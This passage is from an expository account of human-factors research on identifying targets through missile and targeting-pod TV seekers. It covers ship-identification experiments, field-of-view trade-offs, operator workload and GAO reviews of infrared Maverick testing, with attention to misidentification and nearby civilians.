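This result fits the earlier one better than it may seem to, because the images were already large enough for the eye. By the time the observers answered, the buildings were about 11 lines high on average, and they took up more than 15 minutes of arc even from the farthest seat. Making the images larger could therefore help only a little. The observers were right in 68.8 per cent of the 640 runs, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

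### Picking one ship from five

By the late 1970s the Navy was working on an anti-ship missile with an imaging seeker and a radio link, which would let an operator view a group of ships during the missile's flight and choose one. *Effects of Image Exposure Time and Size on Ship Identification on Television* (Whitehurst and Grossman, 1980) examined how long an operator needed to see each image to identify the ship.

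The observers were twelve Navy pilots and bombardier-navigators. Before the test, each man studied photographs of eleven model ships, one of which was the target throughout, and then practised on 60 trials. In each test trial he saw five ships, one at a time and in random order: the target, two other warships and two merchant ships. Each ship appeared for 2, 4 or 6 seconds, with a two-second gap between ships to imitate the time the seeker would need to swing to the next. The ships were 7, 10 or 13 scan lines high, which represented ranges of about 26, 18 and 15 kilometres for a camera with a 5-degree field.

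The men answered twice. While a ship was on the screen they could say "target", which the instructions described as a commitment to attack it, and they were to stay silent if they felt uncertain. After the fifth ship, they had to press a button for the one they thought was the target, even as a pure guess. The forced answers were correct in these percentages of trials:

| Height of ship | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
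|---|---|---|---|
| 7 lines | 50 | 50 | 38 |
| 10 lines | 82 | 88 | 93 |
| 13 lines | 88 | 94 | 93 |

Guessing would give 20 per cent correct answers. When a ship covered 7 lines, the men did better than that, but they were still wrong at least half the time about a ship they had studied that same day. The ship's apparent size was probably not the problem. The men sat only 14 inches from the screen, and if the picture was as tall as on the monitor in the vehicle experiments, a seven-line ship took up about 17 minutes of arc.

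More time did not help at 7 lines either. The drop to 38 per cent at six seconds is odd, and Whitehurst and Grossman suggest that the men had trouble remembering barely visible features over the longer sequence. With 120 trials in each condition, some of the drop may also be due to chance.

Merchant ships made up half of the wrong choices on offer but only 10 of the 194 forced errors at 7 lines. The men could nearly always tell that the target was a warship, and their errors came mostly from picking the wrong one. That mistake might be tolerable in an attack on an enemy fleet, but much less so if the other warship were neutral or friendly.

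### What happened when the aircrew could stay silent

At 7 lines, the men said "target" in only about 14 of every 120 trials. Adding the three viewing times together gives 360 trials at each ship height, and the two ways of answering compare as follows:

| Height of ship | Forced: right | Forced: wrong | Free: right | Free: wrong | Free: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 lines | 166 | 194 | 21 | 21 | 318 |
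| 10 lines | 316 | 44 | 223 | 22 | 115 |
| 13 lines | 330 | 30 | 262 | 24 | 74 |

As the picture got worse, the men attacked less often and kept wrong commitments at about 6 per cent of trials in every row. But when they had to choose a ship, they chose the wrong one nine times as often with the poor picture.

When operators are free to decline and do so, a coarse picture leads mainly to missed opportunities. At 7 lines, declining prevented 173 wrong choices and gave up 145 right ones. At 13 lines, it prevented only 6 wrong choices and gave up 68 right ones, so a commander would have good reason to complain about hesitant crews at 13 lines but little reason at 7.

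The men recognised that the seven-line pictures were generally inadequate, and they rarely felt sure enough to answer. When they did, they were right only half the time, hardly better than when they had to answer every trial. With pictures that coarse, they apparently couldn't tell which of their impressions were reliable. This rests on only 42 answers. Working back from the individual scores, about 16 of them came from one man, who was evidently much readier to attack than his colleagues.

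Bruns and colleagues found that observers had a somewhat better sense of when they were likely to be wrong. In 87 runs, the observer had still not identified the building when the simulated approach ended, about 1.7 kilometres out. When asked for a best guess, observers were right in 55 per cent of those runs, compared with 71 per cent of the others, a smaller difference than one might hope.

The ship experiment showed that trained aircrew can withhold an answer when the picture is poor and the instructions allow it. Their silence is a poor basis for predicting restraint in combat, whatever the rules require of an operator who is unsure. The instructions told the men to stay silent when uncertain, they faced no penalty for doing so, and they knew they would get a second chance to answer a few seconds later. Nobody was waiting for them to destroy the ship.

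### Viewing time and the order of the ships

With 10 or 13 lines, the men did better with four seconds to look than with two, but six seconds was hardly better than four. The extra time increased their willingness to answer more than their accuracy. At 10 lines, going from two seconds to four raised the share of forced answers that were correct from 82 to 88 per cent, while the number of trials in which the men volunteered an answer rose from 56 to 92 out of 120.

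The order of the ships also mattered. The men wrongly committed to another ship in 1.7 per cent of trials when the target came first and in 11 per cent when it came last, presumably because they then had to pass over four other ships, any of which they could mistake for the target. They were also right slightly more often when the target came last, so the extra errors were not simply due to fatigue from waiting.

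Whitehurst and Grossman describe a 1979 analysis in which Ronald Erickson, one of the two researchers behind the vehicle experiments, considered a missile approaching five widely separated ships. He assumed that an operator would inspect each ship for three to five seconds, and found that in many cases the operator could identify only two or three ships before having to decide on an attack. He concluded that a "surgical" strike was not possible in that situation. The ship experiment supports his middle assumption of four seconds.

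An operator who looks at five ships for four seconds each, and takes two seconds to move the seeker between them, needs 28 seconds. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers seven kilometres in that time. If the operator starts earlier, the images are smaller, and at 7 lines even six seconds per ship is not enough. Starting later leaves the missile less room to turn towards a ship on the far side of the group. The operator can save time by attacking the first ship that looks right without checking the rest. According to Whitehurst and Grossman, this reduces accuracy only slightly, but their finding applies to operators who know exactly which ship to look for.

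### What a count of scan lines leaves out

Whitehurst (1977), in *Ship Acquisition on Television*, had measured how far away people could tell a warship from a merchant ship, using models and a camera with a 5.7-degree field. Six employees of the Center took part in the main test of contrast. The range in kilometres at which five of the six gave the right answer roughly followed

$$R = 23.5\,\log_{10} A + 15.5\,\log_{10} B - 8.32\,C - 33.1$$

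where $A$ is the angle between the ship's bow and the line of sight in degrees, $B$ is the contrast with the background in per cent, and $C$ is 1 for a ship lighter than its background and 0 for a darker one. It applies to a ship 152 metres long that the camera sees from between 20 and 70 degrees off the bow.

For a dark ship at 45 degrees with 30 per cent contrast, the formula gives a range of about 29 kilometres, where the ship was 5 lines high. For a light ship at the same angle with 7.5 per cent contrast, it gives 11 kilometres and about 13 lines. The light ship needed more than two and a half times as many lines, even though the people, the camera and the question were the same. The bright wake of a moving ship also shortened the range.

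It is less clear whether light or dark targets are easier to identify in general. In *Warship Discrimination With Electro-Optical Sensors*, Decker (1974) had people choose among four warship silhouettes. They did about 15 per cent better with light ships on grey than with dark ones, the reverse of Whitehurst's result. Which is easier probably depends on what else is in the picture.

Decker also changed the focus of the camera tube while keeping the ships the same size. The sharpest setting produced 40 per cent more correct answers than the blurriest. A requirement that specifies only the number of lines is therefore incomplete, because the same number of lines yields fewer correct answers when the image is blurred.

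The number of lines aircrew needed depended on what they were asked to identify. Comparing results at the Center, Whitehurst and Grossman estimated that 90 per cent accuracy took about 9 lines when aircrew had to pick one familiar ship from five. Saying whether a ship was a warship or a merchant took 16 to 21 lines, and naming which of four warships was on the screen took about 25 (an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested). Picking out a familiar ship can take fewer lines than judging a ship's class because the observer only has to notice whether one known outline matches, while someone judging class has to deal with whatever ship appears. A pilot with a photograph of the target has the first kind of task, and one sent to look for enemy vehicles along a road has a task closer to the second.

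In Wagner's *Target Detection With Color Versus Black and White Television* (1975), ten men searching a moving terrain model found 74 per cent of the model tanks in colour and 69 per cent in black and white. His *Target Acquisition With Color Versus Black and White Television*, published later that year, reports two larger experiments in which forty people searched for pairs of tanks or trucks and then said which they had found. Colour helped them find reddish-brown vehicles among green and brown scenery, but not tell a tank from a truck. The black-and-white screens of the early Mavericks were therefore probably less of a handicap than the limited number of lines, at least for judging a vehicle by its shape.

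In the same two experiments, observers sometimes reported and named vehicles that were not there, an error that is impossible when the target is always somewhere on a list. This happened 59 times with the wider of two camera views, and two of the twenty observers made 34 of these reports. The instructions had told observers not to guess wildly, but also that they need not be absolutely positive.

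### How far the results carry over to a cockpit

Most of these experiments had only six to sixteen participants, whose performance varied widely. In the ship experiment, at 13 lines and two seconds, one man correctly committed to the target in 20 per cent of trials and another in all of them.

The targets were also models or photographs, and the observers sat in quiet rooms with their heads against a rest or their eyes at a fixed distance. They did not fly, navigate or talk on the radio. Whitehurst and Grossman say they did not know how stress and vibration would change the viewing time an operator needs. This was normal for the period. Kuperman (1980), in *Sensor-Aided Target Acquisition Simulation Studies*, surveyed 35 laboratory studies for the Air Force and found that only five used pictures recorded directly from the real world, while over 40 per cent used terrain models. Flight tests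 were very expensive and gave researchers little control over the conditions.

People tended to identify targets less accurately as the pictures became more realistic. Bruns and colleagues compared three sets of results. People correctly identified 98 per cent of letters and numbers, 84 per cent of vehicles against a plain background, and about 63 per cent of real targets in reconnaissance photographs that the camera zoomed into. The studies differed in other ways too, so realism may not explain the whole decline.

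The briefing is a more serious limitation than the scale models. Every ship trial included the target, and every vehicle was on the card, so aircrew never had to reject a group of five ships without the target or a civilian vehicle that resembled one on the card. The experiments therefore measure how well people find a target that is certain to be present. Apart from the phantom tanks and trucks in Wagner's results, they do not measure how often people report a target that is absent.

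Most of these differences would make identification harder in an aircraft than in the laboratory, but a few would make it easier. A real target appears larger as the weapon approaches, whereas the ships stayed the same size during each look. The videotape in the ship experiment also had lower horizontal resolution than a live picture might have had. The laboratory scores are probably close to the best an operator could expect with a television of that era.

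The observers also did not have to find the right part of the landscape, because in Wagner's experiments the camera travelled along a fixed track and every target passed through the picture. Narrowing the view from 4.5 degrees to 3.25 raised the share of targets found from 41 per cent to 86, even though each target stayed on the screen for 6.6 seconds instead of 10. Among the vehicles that people found, correct identifications rose from 87 per cent to 99. The narrower view made everything on the screen larger without excluding any targets.

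## What does a narrow field of view hide?

Wagner's observers had a camera on a fixed track, but a pilot has to decide where to point the seeker. The narrower the view, the more of the landscape stays off the screen. Aircrew and engineers call this loss of context the soda-straw problem, and display researchers also call it the keyhole effect.

The origin of the phrase "soda straw" is unclear, but people were applying it to drones by the end of the 1990s. A briefing slide from about 1999, *Tactical UAV Sensor Evolution*, uses it for the narrow-view camera of the Aquila, an American drone of the 1980s, and for the cameras of two later drones, the Hunter and the Outrider. According to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2011), people made the same comparison for older night-vision goggles, even though these had a fairly wide view of 40 degrees. Wearers had to keep looking around, which tired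 them and caused some accidents. The B model Maverick's 2.5-degree view is a sixteenth as wide, though its pilot can look up from the screen and out of the canopy.

### The price of a longer lens

A camera with a field of view of $\theta$ shows a strip of the scene whose width at range $R$ is

$$W = 2R\tan(\theta/2)$$

At three kilometres, with a square picture of 485 displayed lines and a vehicle 2.3 metres high, this gives:

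| Field of view | Width of scene | Share of the 6-degree view's area | Lines on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 314 m | all | 3.6 |
| 2.5 degrees | 131 m | about a sixth | 8.5 |
| 1.5 degrees | 79 m | a sixteenth | 14.2 |

Halving the field of view twice, from 6 degrees to 1.5, puts four times as many lines on the vehicle but shows only a sixteenth of the area. Of these three views, only the narrowest gives the ten lines that Erickson and Hemingway recommended for identifying a vehicle, and it spans less ground than the length of a football pitch.

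These widths are measured across the line of sight. From a low-flying aircraft, the view covers much more ground along the line of sight, but shows it in poor detail. From a height of 500 metres, a 1.5-degree view centred on a target three kilometres away is 79 metres wide and about 475 metres deep. Each scan line then covers roughly a metre of depth, so a ditch or a track running across the picture may take up only a line or two.

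A designer can partly avoid the trade-off between field of view and detail. Moser and MacMeekin (1973), working for the US Navy, combined a thermal imager's resolution, sensitivity, field of view and frame rate into one index of performance, and linked it to the width of the optics and the number of infrared detectors. To widen the view without losing detail, a designer must therefore use bigger optics, add detectors, or accept lower sensitivity or a lower frame rate. The pilot cannot make these changes, because the weapon's optics and detectors are already fixed when it goes on the aircraft.

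With a narrow view, the pilot may never find the target, may mistake one vehicle for another seen earlier through the canopy, or may lock onto the right vehicle without seeing the people beside it. An aid that solves one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Finding the target

A pilot with a 1.5-degree view has to look at sixteen patches to cover the area of one 6-degree view. At one second per patch, the search takes 16 seconds. An aircraft flying at 540 knots covers 4.4 kilometres in that time, which is more than the three kilometres to the target. The pilot needs a way to shorten the search, such as a wider view, a set of coordinates or a good look outside.

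Pilots used all of these in the *F-16 Advanced Electro-Optical Pod Field-of-View Simulation Study* (1978). General Dynamics, the F-16's manufacturer, conducted the study for the US Air Force, which was choosing lenses for a targeting pod, a separate steerable camera that the aircraft would carry. The pilot could switch the pod's television camera between a wide and a narrow field of view. General Dynamics paired a 6-degree wide view with a narrow view of either 1.5 or 0.86 degrees, and a 3-degree wide view with the 0.86-degree one.

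The pilots sat in a mock-up of an F-16 cockpit in Orlando, Florida. Two television probes hung over a 1:1,200-scale model of West German countryside that measured 80 feet by 40 feet. One probe supplied the view through the windscreen and the other the pod's picture. In most runs the pilot approached at 500 feet and 540 knots, climbed briefly to find the target, locked the pod's tracker onto it and attacked, while staying below a simulated cloud ceiling.

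There were three experiments, one for each weapon:

- With a laser-guided bomb, pilots attacked large fixed targets such as bridges, fuel tanks and hangars. The navigation system pointed the pod at stored coordinates.
- With a laser-guided version of the Maverick, they attacked groups of armoured vehicles and some fixed targets, again with stored coordinates.
- With a small short-range missile, they looked for armoured vehicles without coordinates, and had to spot the target area through the windscreen before searching with the pod.

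Each pilot made three runs with every pair of lenses from each of three distances, for a total of 27 runs per experiment. The Air Force sent eight pilots with experience of other attack aircraft, but a breakdown at the facility stopped two of them from finishing. Together, the remaining six completed 162 valid runs in each experiment.

After each experiment, and again at the end, the pilots rated the lenses on scales from 0 to 10. Their average workload ratings were 4.43 for the 6 and 1.5 pair, 5.20 for the 6 and 0.86 pair, and 7.29 for the 3 and 0.86 pair. All three differences were statistically significant. The pilots ranked the pairs in the same order for effectiveness, with the 6 and 1.5 pair as the best.

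The objective measures gave weaker support. Pilots generally took less time and fewer control actions to lock on with the 6 and 1.5 pair, although in the third experiment that pair did no better than the 6 and 0.86 pair. Success rates did not differ significantly between the pairs. General Dynamics attributed this to the small number of pilots and the large differences between them, and relied mainly on the ratings.

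The preference for the 1.5-degree view over the 0.86-degree view may be partly a preference for a clearer picture. The Air Force had wanted to test a 1-degree view, but the first attempt to produce one gave an unusable picture. Martin Marietta then made a new lens, which came out at 0.86 degrees and was visibly less clear than the 1.5-degree lens. The pilots knew about the defect and had seen a tape of a good 1-degree picture, but General Dynamics conceded that the poor video still biased the results by an unknown amount.

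The comparison between the two pairs with the 0.86-degree lens is cleaner, because only the wide view changed. Halving it from 6 degrees to 3 raised the workload rating by about two points. This may be because General Dynamics displaced the stored coordinates by 1,000 feet (305 metres) in a random direction to imitate navigation errors. In the bomb experiment, the pod's picture came on at 6, 4.5 or 3 nautical miles. If the error lay directly across the line of sight, a 3-degree view would have missed the target at all three distances. A 6-degree view would have included it at the two longer distances and missed it by only about 14 metres at the shortest.

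Pilots' comments and the other measures led General Dynamics to these judgements:

| Field of view | Searching | Checking the target | Locking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | Excellent at all ranges | Good at medium to close range for large targets, close only for vehicles | Good at all ranges for large targets, medium to close for vehicles |
| 3 degrees | Too narrow | Good at all ranges | Good at all ranges |
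| 1.5 degrees | Too narrow | Excellent at all ranges | Good at all ranges for vehicles, long to medium for large targets |

The company judged the 0.86-degree view too narrow for the distances in the study. Pilots also used the 1.5-degree view to acquire targets significantly more often than the 0.86-degree view.

In the two longer-range conditions of the Maverick experiment, however, pilots fired from significantly further away with the 3- and 0.86-degree pair of views than with the 6- and 0.86-degree pair. A 3-degree view has twice the detail of a 6-degree view, so pilots could probably lock onto a vehicle with it sooner, without relying on the blurry 0.86-degree lens. The size of the jump between views may also matter. Switching from 6 degrees to 0.86 removes about 98 per cent of the area shown on the screen, and a pilot who has not centred the target carefully will lose it.

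In the third experiment, pilots failed to acquire the target in 78 of the 162 runs. In 61 of those failures, they did not spot the target area through the windscreen in time. No pair of lenses could have helped much, because the pilots did not know where to point them. Pilots would presumably do better in a real aircraft, since the simulated windscreen was a 500-line black-and-white television picture that measured only 50 degrees diagonally.

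The evidence for giving a pilot both a wide and a narrow view is reasonably good, although no pilots in the study flew with a single fixed view for comparison. General Dynamics scored whether pilots locked onto the assigned target and did not measure what else they noticed around it.

### Keeping one's bearings

Suppose a pilot sees two groups of vehicles through the canopy, 200 metres apart, with a bridge between them. A controller has said the enemy vehicles are north of the bridge. At three kilometres, a 6-degree view can include both groups and the bridge. A 1.5-degree view of one group leaves out the other group and the bridge, so the pilot may not be able to tell from the screen which group it is.

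Pointing errors make this worse. If the seeker points one degree to the side of where the pilot thinks it does, the centre of the picture shifts by 52 metres at three kilometres. The target is still inside the 6-degree view but outside the 1.5-degree view, which may show another vehicle instead. With two fields of view, the pilot can match the bridge and the road to the scene outside before zooming in. The early television Mavericks had only one field of view each, so their pilots had to make the match within that view.

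The picture may also be oriented differently from the briefing map, which usually has north at the top. The top of a camera picture shows whatever lies furthest along the line of sight. Rabe and Hansman (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Cognitive Reference Frames on Unmanned Aircraft Operations*, give the example of a drone operator who has to look at the north-eastern of several basketball hoops. If the drone is north of the court and looking south, north-east is at the lower left of the picture. An operator who forgets this will pick the hoop at the upper right, which is the south-western one.

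Rabe and Hansman ran four simulator experiments with a total of eighty people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An arrow on the video that points north, the usual remedy for disorientation, helped people with the simple task of working out which way the picture faced, but made no significant difference when they had to find a target. Turning the displays to the same orientation did shorten the time to find a target. The arrow may have helped less because operators still had to do the rotation mentally.

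A map can also show where the camera is looking. Trinh (1998), in *Investigation of Visual Cueing Aids for UAV Targeting for Real-Time Waypoint Re-Allocation*, tested this idea for a small surveillance drone meant to be fired from a naval gun. Eight graduate students, one of them a pilot, steered a simulated drone by placing points on a map. They had to keep a target in the camera's view for a total of one minute. In half of the runs, the map outlined the ground that the camera was showing.

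With a camera facing sideways, the outline cut the average mission time by 26 per cent, which was suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard. With a camera facing forwards, the reduction was 12 per cent and could easily have been chance. The students said the outline saved them from working out which side of the drone the camera was on. They evidently needed this help even though the camera's view was 36 degrees wide and covered about a square mile of ground, far more than any Maverick's.

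Trinh also found that people can prefer the display they perform worse with. The students found the forward camera easier to use, but completed the mission 25 to 36 per cent faster with the sideways one. Their task differed from the F-16 pilots' task, but the finding is a reason not to rely too heavily on the pilots' ratings, particularly where success rates showed no difference.

Other researchers have added information to the video. Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2006) had people control a drone camera's direction and zoom to find and mark targets. Computer-drawn symbols over the picture improved people's awareness of the situation, lowered their workload and helped them mark points faster. Another approach surrounds the live picture with a computer-drawn view of the nearby terrain, so the video looks like a small window in a much larger landscape. *'Picture-in-Picture' Augmentation of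 UAV Workstation Video Display* (Ruff, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2007) reports that an earlier Air Force Research Laboratory study found this helped people locate landmarks faster. In a second test, Ruff and colleagues again found that people performed better when searching for landmarks.

These aids are only as accurate as the computer's estimates of where the camera and the target are. An error of 305 metres, like the one in the F-16 simulation, would put a target symbol almost four picture widths away in a 1.5-degree view at three kilometres. A smaller error could be more dangerous, because the symbol might sit directly on a neighbouring vehicle.

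The computer-drawn landscape also comes from stored data, so it can include the river and the hills but not a bus that pulled up five minutes ago. It helps the operator work out which part of the landscape is on the screen, but not who is standing just outside the picture.

### Seeing who is near the target

With a 1.5-degree view centred on a truck three kilometres away, the picture ends 39 metres to either side of the truck. A friendly vehicle 50 metres to the left would not appear, and the pilot could not tell from the screen that it was there, because the picture would look the same if the truck were surrounded by empty desert.

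Zooming out shows more of the surroundings but in less detail. In the 6-degree view at three kilometres, each line covers 65 centimetres, so a person half a metre wide takes up less than one line. An even chance of detection requires at least two lines across the target's smaller dimension, according to Johnson's figures. If detail is equally fine in both directions, the pilot has that chance only when the view is no wider than about 2.3 degrees, or 121 metres. The F-16 pod's narrow view therefore has enough detail to show people but leaves most of them out, while its wide view includes them in too little detail to be visible. A group of people or a moving person would be easier to notice, but the difficulty would remain.

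When a weapon sends back video during flight, a fixed viewing angle covers less ground as the weapon approaches, so the operator sees the target in more detail but less of its surroundings. A 2.5-degree view is 131 metres wide at three kilometres, 44 metres at one kilometre and 22 metres at 500 metres.

A moving object can stay out of the picture for the whole flight. For example, suppose a missile is flying at 250 metres a second with a 2.5-degree camera centred on a parked truck. A bus is approaching the truck from the side at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) and will reach it at the moment of impact. When the missile is three kilometres away, the bus is 180 metres from the truck, but the picture shows only 65 metres either side of the truck. At one kilometre, the bus is 60 metres from the truck and the picture shows only 22 metres either side. The bus stays outside the shrinking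 picture until impact, so the operator never sees it.

For a missile of speed $V$, this happens to anything that crosses the line of sight faster than

$$v = V\tan(\theta/2)$$

and is due to reach the target at the moment of impact. At 250 metres a second, the limit is about 20 kilometres an hour for a 2.5-degree view and 47 for a 6-degree view. If the bus passes the truck one second before impact instead, it appears on the screen about a second and a half before impact, which is too late to do much about it. (In some real strikes, too, people entered the picture only at the end.)

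Some of this loss disappears if the operator can look around. In *Effects of Visual Interaction Methods on Simulated Unmanned Aircraft Operator Situational Awareness* (Terwilliger, 2012), 150 people looked at a simulated scene of coloured triangles, circles and squares, three screens wide and three screens high. Thirty people had a fixed view of the middle ninth of the scene. The others could move the view with a joystick, a head tracker or one of two kinds of thumb switch. The simulation stopped five times, and each time the experimenter asked three questions about the scene, such as how many blue objects it contained.

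People with the fixed view scored 54.6 per cent on average. Those who could move the view scored between 92 and 95 per cent, with no significant difference among the four controls. Much of the gap was built into the test, because people with the fixed view couldn't count blue shapes that never appeared on their screen. More informatively, people could build a good understanding of the whole scene from small pieces, whichever control they used.

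They had favourable conditions for doing so. Nothing in the scene moved, they had no aircraft to fly, and they had 99 seconds before the first set of questions. A pilot closing at 540 knots covers 27 kilometres in that time. Terwilliger chose a stationary scene to represent a drone waiting on the ground, and left flight and attacks to later research.

A pilot also cannot check the surroundings through the seeker while keeping it on the target. If the pilot moves the seeker before lock-on, they lose sight of the target and have to find it again. Moving it after lock-on breaks the lock, so the pilot can then check the surroundings only by other means, such as their own eyes or a second camera.

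### Cameras that cover a wide area in detail

A camera with enough picture elements could show the target and its surroundings sharply at once. To match the detail of the 1.5-degree view across 6 degrees, a camera needs about 1,940 lines instead of 485, and sixteen times as many picture elements. Across 60 degrees, it needs 19,400 lines.

Cost was long an obstacle. *Tactical UAV Sensor Evolution* gives a price of about $250,000 for the Aquila's soda-straw sensor and $400,000 for the Hunter's. RISTA II, a sensor that added a wide-area scan to a thermal imager, cost about $800,000 and is marked "too expensive" on the slide. The slide also proposes combining a scanning camera with a radar that detects moving vehicles, for about $100,000. It is a sales pitch, however, and gives no measurements of whether operators noticed more or made fewer mistakes.

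A wide view is easier to achieve when fine detail isn't needed. Baxter, Massie and Bartolac describe an infrared camera with a fisheye lens that images an entire hemisphere onto one detector chip. They suggest it for uses such as early warning and fire detection, where it is enough to see a bright spot in roughly the right direction. If the chip had 1,000 detectors across 180 degrees, each would cover more than nine metres at a range of three kilometres, so a whole tank would fit inside one pixel.

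Ordinary cameras have improved much since the Maverick's television. A current 4K video camera has 2,160 lines. At three kilometres, it could cover a scene 540 metres high, seven times the width of the 1.5-degree view, with each line spanning 25 centimetres. That is about the detail needed for an even chance of detecting one person.

The operator still has to see the whole scene in enough detail to identify a vehicle. In the experiments at China Lake, a vehicle had to take up more than about 14 minutes of arc at the eye for reliable identification. If one screen shows the whole 540-metre scene, a vehicle 2.3 metres high reaches that size only when the screen is about as tall as its distance from the operator's eyes. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, the screen must be nearly 60 centimetres tall, which is possible at a desk on the ground but hardly in a fighter cockpit. On a smaller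 screen, the operator has to enlarge part of the picture and so loses sight of the rest. The camera still records the whole scene, so a second person could watch the remainder, if one is available and has a way to stop the attack in time.

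## How much can a busy pilot check before locking?

A single-seat aircraft such as the A-10 or the F-16 has no second person to watch the rest of the scene. The pilot judges the seeker's picture while also flying, navigating, talking on the radio and looking out for anyone trying to shoot the aircraft down, extra tasks that the observers in the China Lake laboratory did not have.

### What else the pilot has to do

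On the way to lock-on, a single-seat pilot has to:

- keep the aircraft clear of the ground and of other aircraft
- find the initial point, steer to the target area and search for it outside
- listen to the radio and answer it
- notice warnings that an enemy radar has found the aircraft, and dodge if necessary
- remember where friendly troops and civilians are supposed to be
- choose a missile, set the switches and adjust the brightness and contrast of the screen
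- judge the distance, fire before coming too close and plan the turn away

The radio alone can take up much of a pilot's attention. *Viper FAC-A* (McDaniels, 2000) gives an example of the first message an F-16 pilot might have heard on arriving over Kosovo in 1999 to direct other aircraft's strikes. The message lists possible military vehicles in a tree line, civilian vehicles leaving a town, recent gun and missile fire, six groups of aircraft, a drone and an area where nobody may drop bombs. McDaniels, who flew 16 of these missions, says the workload only grows from there. A pilot who is only attacking has less to manage but still has to follow some of the same radio traffic.

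In the two-seat F-4, the first fighter to use the Maverick in combat, the crew could divide the work. The pilot put the gunsight on the target while the officer in the back seat moved the tracking gate over it and locked, according to *Sierra Hotel* (Anderegg, 2001), an Air Force history by a former F-4 instructor. In an A-10 or F-16, the pilot does both. GAO (1983) reported that the Air Force mainly intended the infrared Maverick for these two aircraft.

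Even a two-person crew could make switch errors with the F-4's Pave Spike targeting pod. The pod had three ways of finding a target, and a good crew might plan to try all three during one climbing attack. Anderegg thought the chance of a mistake was very high. If someone pressed a switch out of sequence, the pod's view wandered around the sky or the ground, and nobody was examining the target until the crew found the error.

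### Six seconds

In the earlier example of a seeker with a 2.5-degree view, an observer has an even chance of recognising a vehicle's class at 3.2 kilometres and identifying its type at 2.0 kilometres. An aircraft closing at 200 metres a second (about 390 knots) covers the 1.2 kilometres between those ranges in six seconds.

The pilot can't spend all six seconds studying the vehicle. Two one-second glances, at the ground ahead and at the warning display, leave four seconds. In the ship experiment, looking for longer than about four seconds improved accuracy only a little. Locking takes roughly another four to eight seconds with the A model, so a pilot who starts at 3.2 kilometres finishes between 2.4 and 1.6 kilometres. The pilot can look at the vehicle while lining up the crosshairs, but not with full attention.

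Waiting another four and a half seconds would bring the aircraft to 1.1 kilometres, where the chance of identification reaches about 90 per cent. But guns and missiles may be travelling with the tanks, and every second brings the aircraft 200 metres closer to them. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), a review of how the US armed forces had tested six major weapons, explains that locking demands "undivided pilot attention" and that any evasive turn takes the target out of the seeker's view. The pilot may then not have time to find it again.

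Students at the F-4 weapons school at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, planned for even less time. They expected to fight at low altitude in Europe, so they practised popping up over a ridge and firing within five seconds of levelling the wings. At 200 metres a second, a pilot who levels out 3.2 kilometres from the target and takes five seconds to fire is then 2.2 kilometres away, where the chance of identifying the target is still less than 50%.

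Anderegg reports that at least 90 per cent of the live missiles hit in every year of the firing programme, although many students had never used a Maverick before the course. But the targets were old tank hulks on a desert range in clear weather. Five seconds was enough for students to find and lock onto a tank they knew was there, and they did not have to work out whose it was.

### The dispute over the infrared Maverick

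The best-documented argument about what a busy pilot can see through a seeker concerns the infrared Maverick, the AGM-65D. The Air Force wanted about 60,000 of them, mainly to stop Soviet-bloc tanks in Central Europe. It tested the missile or its tracker in Louisiana in 1977, in West Germany in 1978 and at five American sites between February 1981 and August 1982.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Washington Post called the Maverick programme a "Fiasco in Weaponsland". Other critics said that pilots saw only "a bunch of bright spots", or that using the seeker was like "looking at the world through a drinking straw". The Los Angeles Times' *Maverick Makes Perfect Score* (February 1985) reports critics' charge that the narrow view made it virtually impossible for a pilot to spot a target.

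GAO, Congress's auditor, reported on the missile in June 1982 and again in May 1983. It deleted almost all the success rates from the public version of the second report because they were classified. The tables list every aircraft and type of mission, but the cells are empty. GAO also did not interview the pilots, because it could not grant them confidentiality. The report therefore shows how the Air Force ran and scored the tests, but not how often pilots locked onto the wrong thing or how hard they found the work.

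### What counted as a valid target

On most test passes, the pilot flew the attack, locked the seeker and simulated a launch with the missile still on the aircraft. The testers scored whether the locked object was a valid target. Most valid targets were vehicles standing in for Soviet ones. At a mock fuel depot, a large fuel bladder and 192 drums counted as valid, but two empty earth enclosures did not.

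Pilots who could not find a target within an acceptable time broke off, and the testers recorded an aborted pass. Nobody had defined an acceptable time, so one pilot might give up where another kept looking. One abort rate does seem to have survived the deletions. It is 25 per cent, for passes on which the pilot had some aid to finding the target, and the rate for pilots using only their eyes was apparently lower. (That doesn't show that the aids did harm, because different aircraft carried them on different missions.)

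GAO reports valid targets both as a share of simulated launches and as a share of all passes, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose pilots make 100 passes, abort 25 and lock onto a valid target in 66 of the other 75. They succeed in 88 per cent of launches but only 66 per cent of passes. The 25 aborts would waste fuel and expose the aircraft, while the nine bad launches would destroy something that was not a target.

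Alton Keel, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, told Congress in 1982 that the missile had shown a 60 to 80 per cent probability of acquiring a valid target. If he meant a share of passes, many of the failures may have been aborts. If he meant a share of launches, 20 to 40 per cent of the simulated missiles would have flown at something other than a valid target. The first reading fits better with the Air Force's statement that pilots had no difficulty telling armoured vehicles from others, but the public figures don't show which he meant.

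Even a perfect score would not show that pilots could make a positive identification in war. The testers had put vehicles on the range for pilots to attack, so recognising a vehicle was usually enough. Some close-support tests were more realistic because a second armoured force fired back. But GAO does not describe pilots being scored on whether they could tell that a crew had abandoned its tank or surrendered, or that civilians were nearby.

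Research that GAO quotes found that a vehicle's heat pattern in infrared pictures depended more on the weather and on how the vehicle had recently been running than on its type. A pilot who has learned what a tank looks like on a warm afternoon may not find the same bright patches on a cold morning.

### Fifteen passes over familiar ground

Pilots trained in the area where they flew their test missions, and a mission could include up to 15 passes. By the tenth pass, a pilot presumably knew where the road bent and which shapes were tanks, so the later passes tested memory as well as eyesight.

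The Air Force replied that pilots in a war would also fly repeatedly over the same area and have detailed briefings. Both would help a pilot find the road, but a moving column will not be where it was on the last pass. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted new tests over unfamiliar ground. The test plan kept training and testing on separate ranges or sites, allowed only two valid passes per mission and required their approaches to differ by at least 90 degrees.

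Knowing the target's location did not guarantee a valid launch. F-111 crews attacking the mock fuel depot had its exact position, and the same pilot flew all of those missions, but the missions were still in the four groups with the lowest rates of valid launches.

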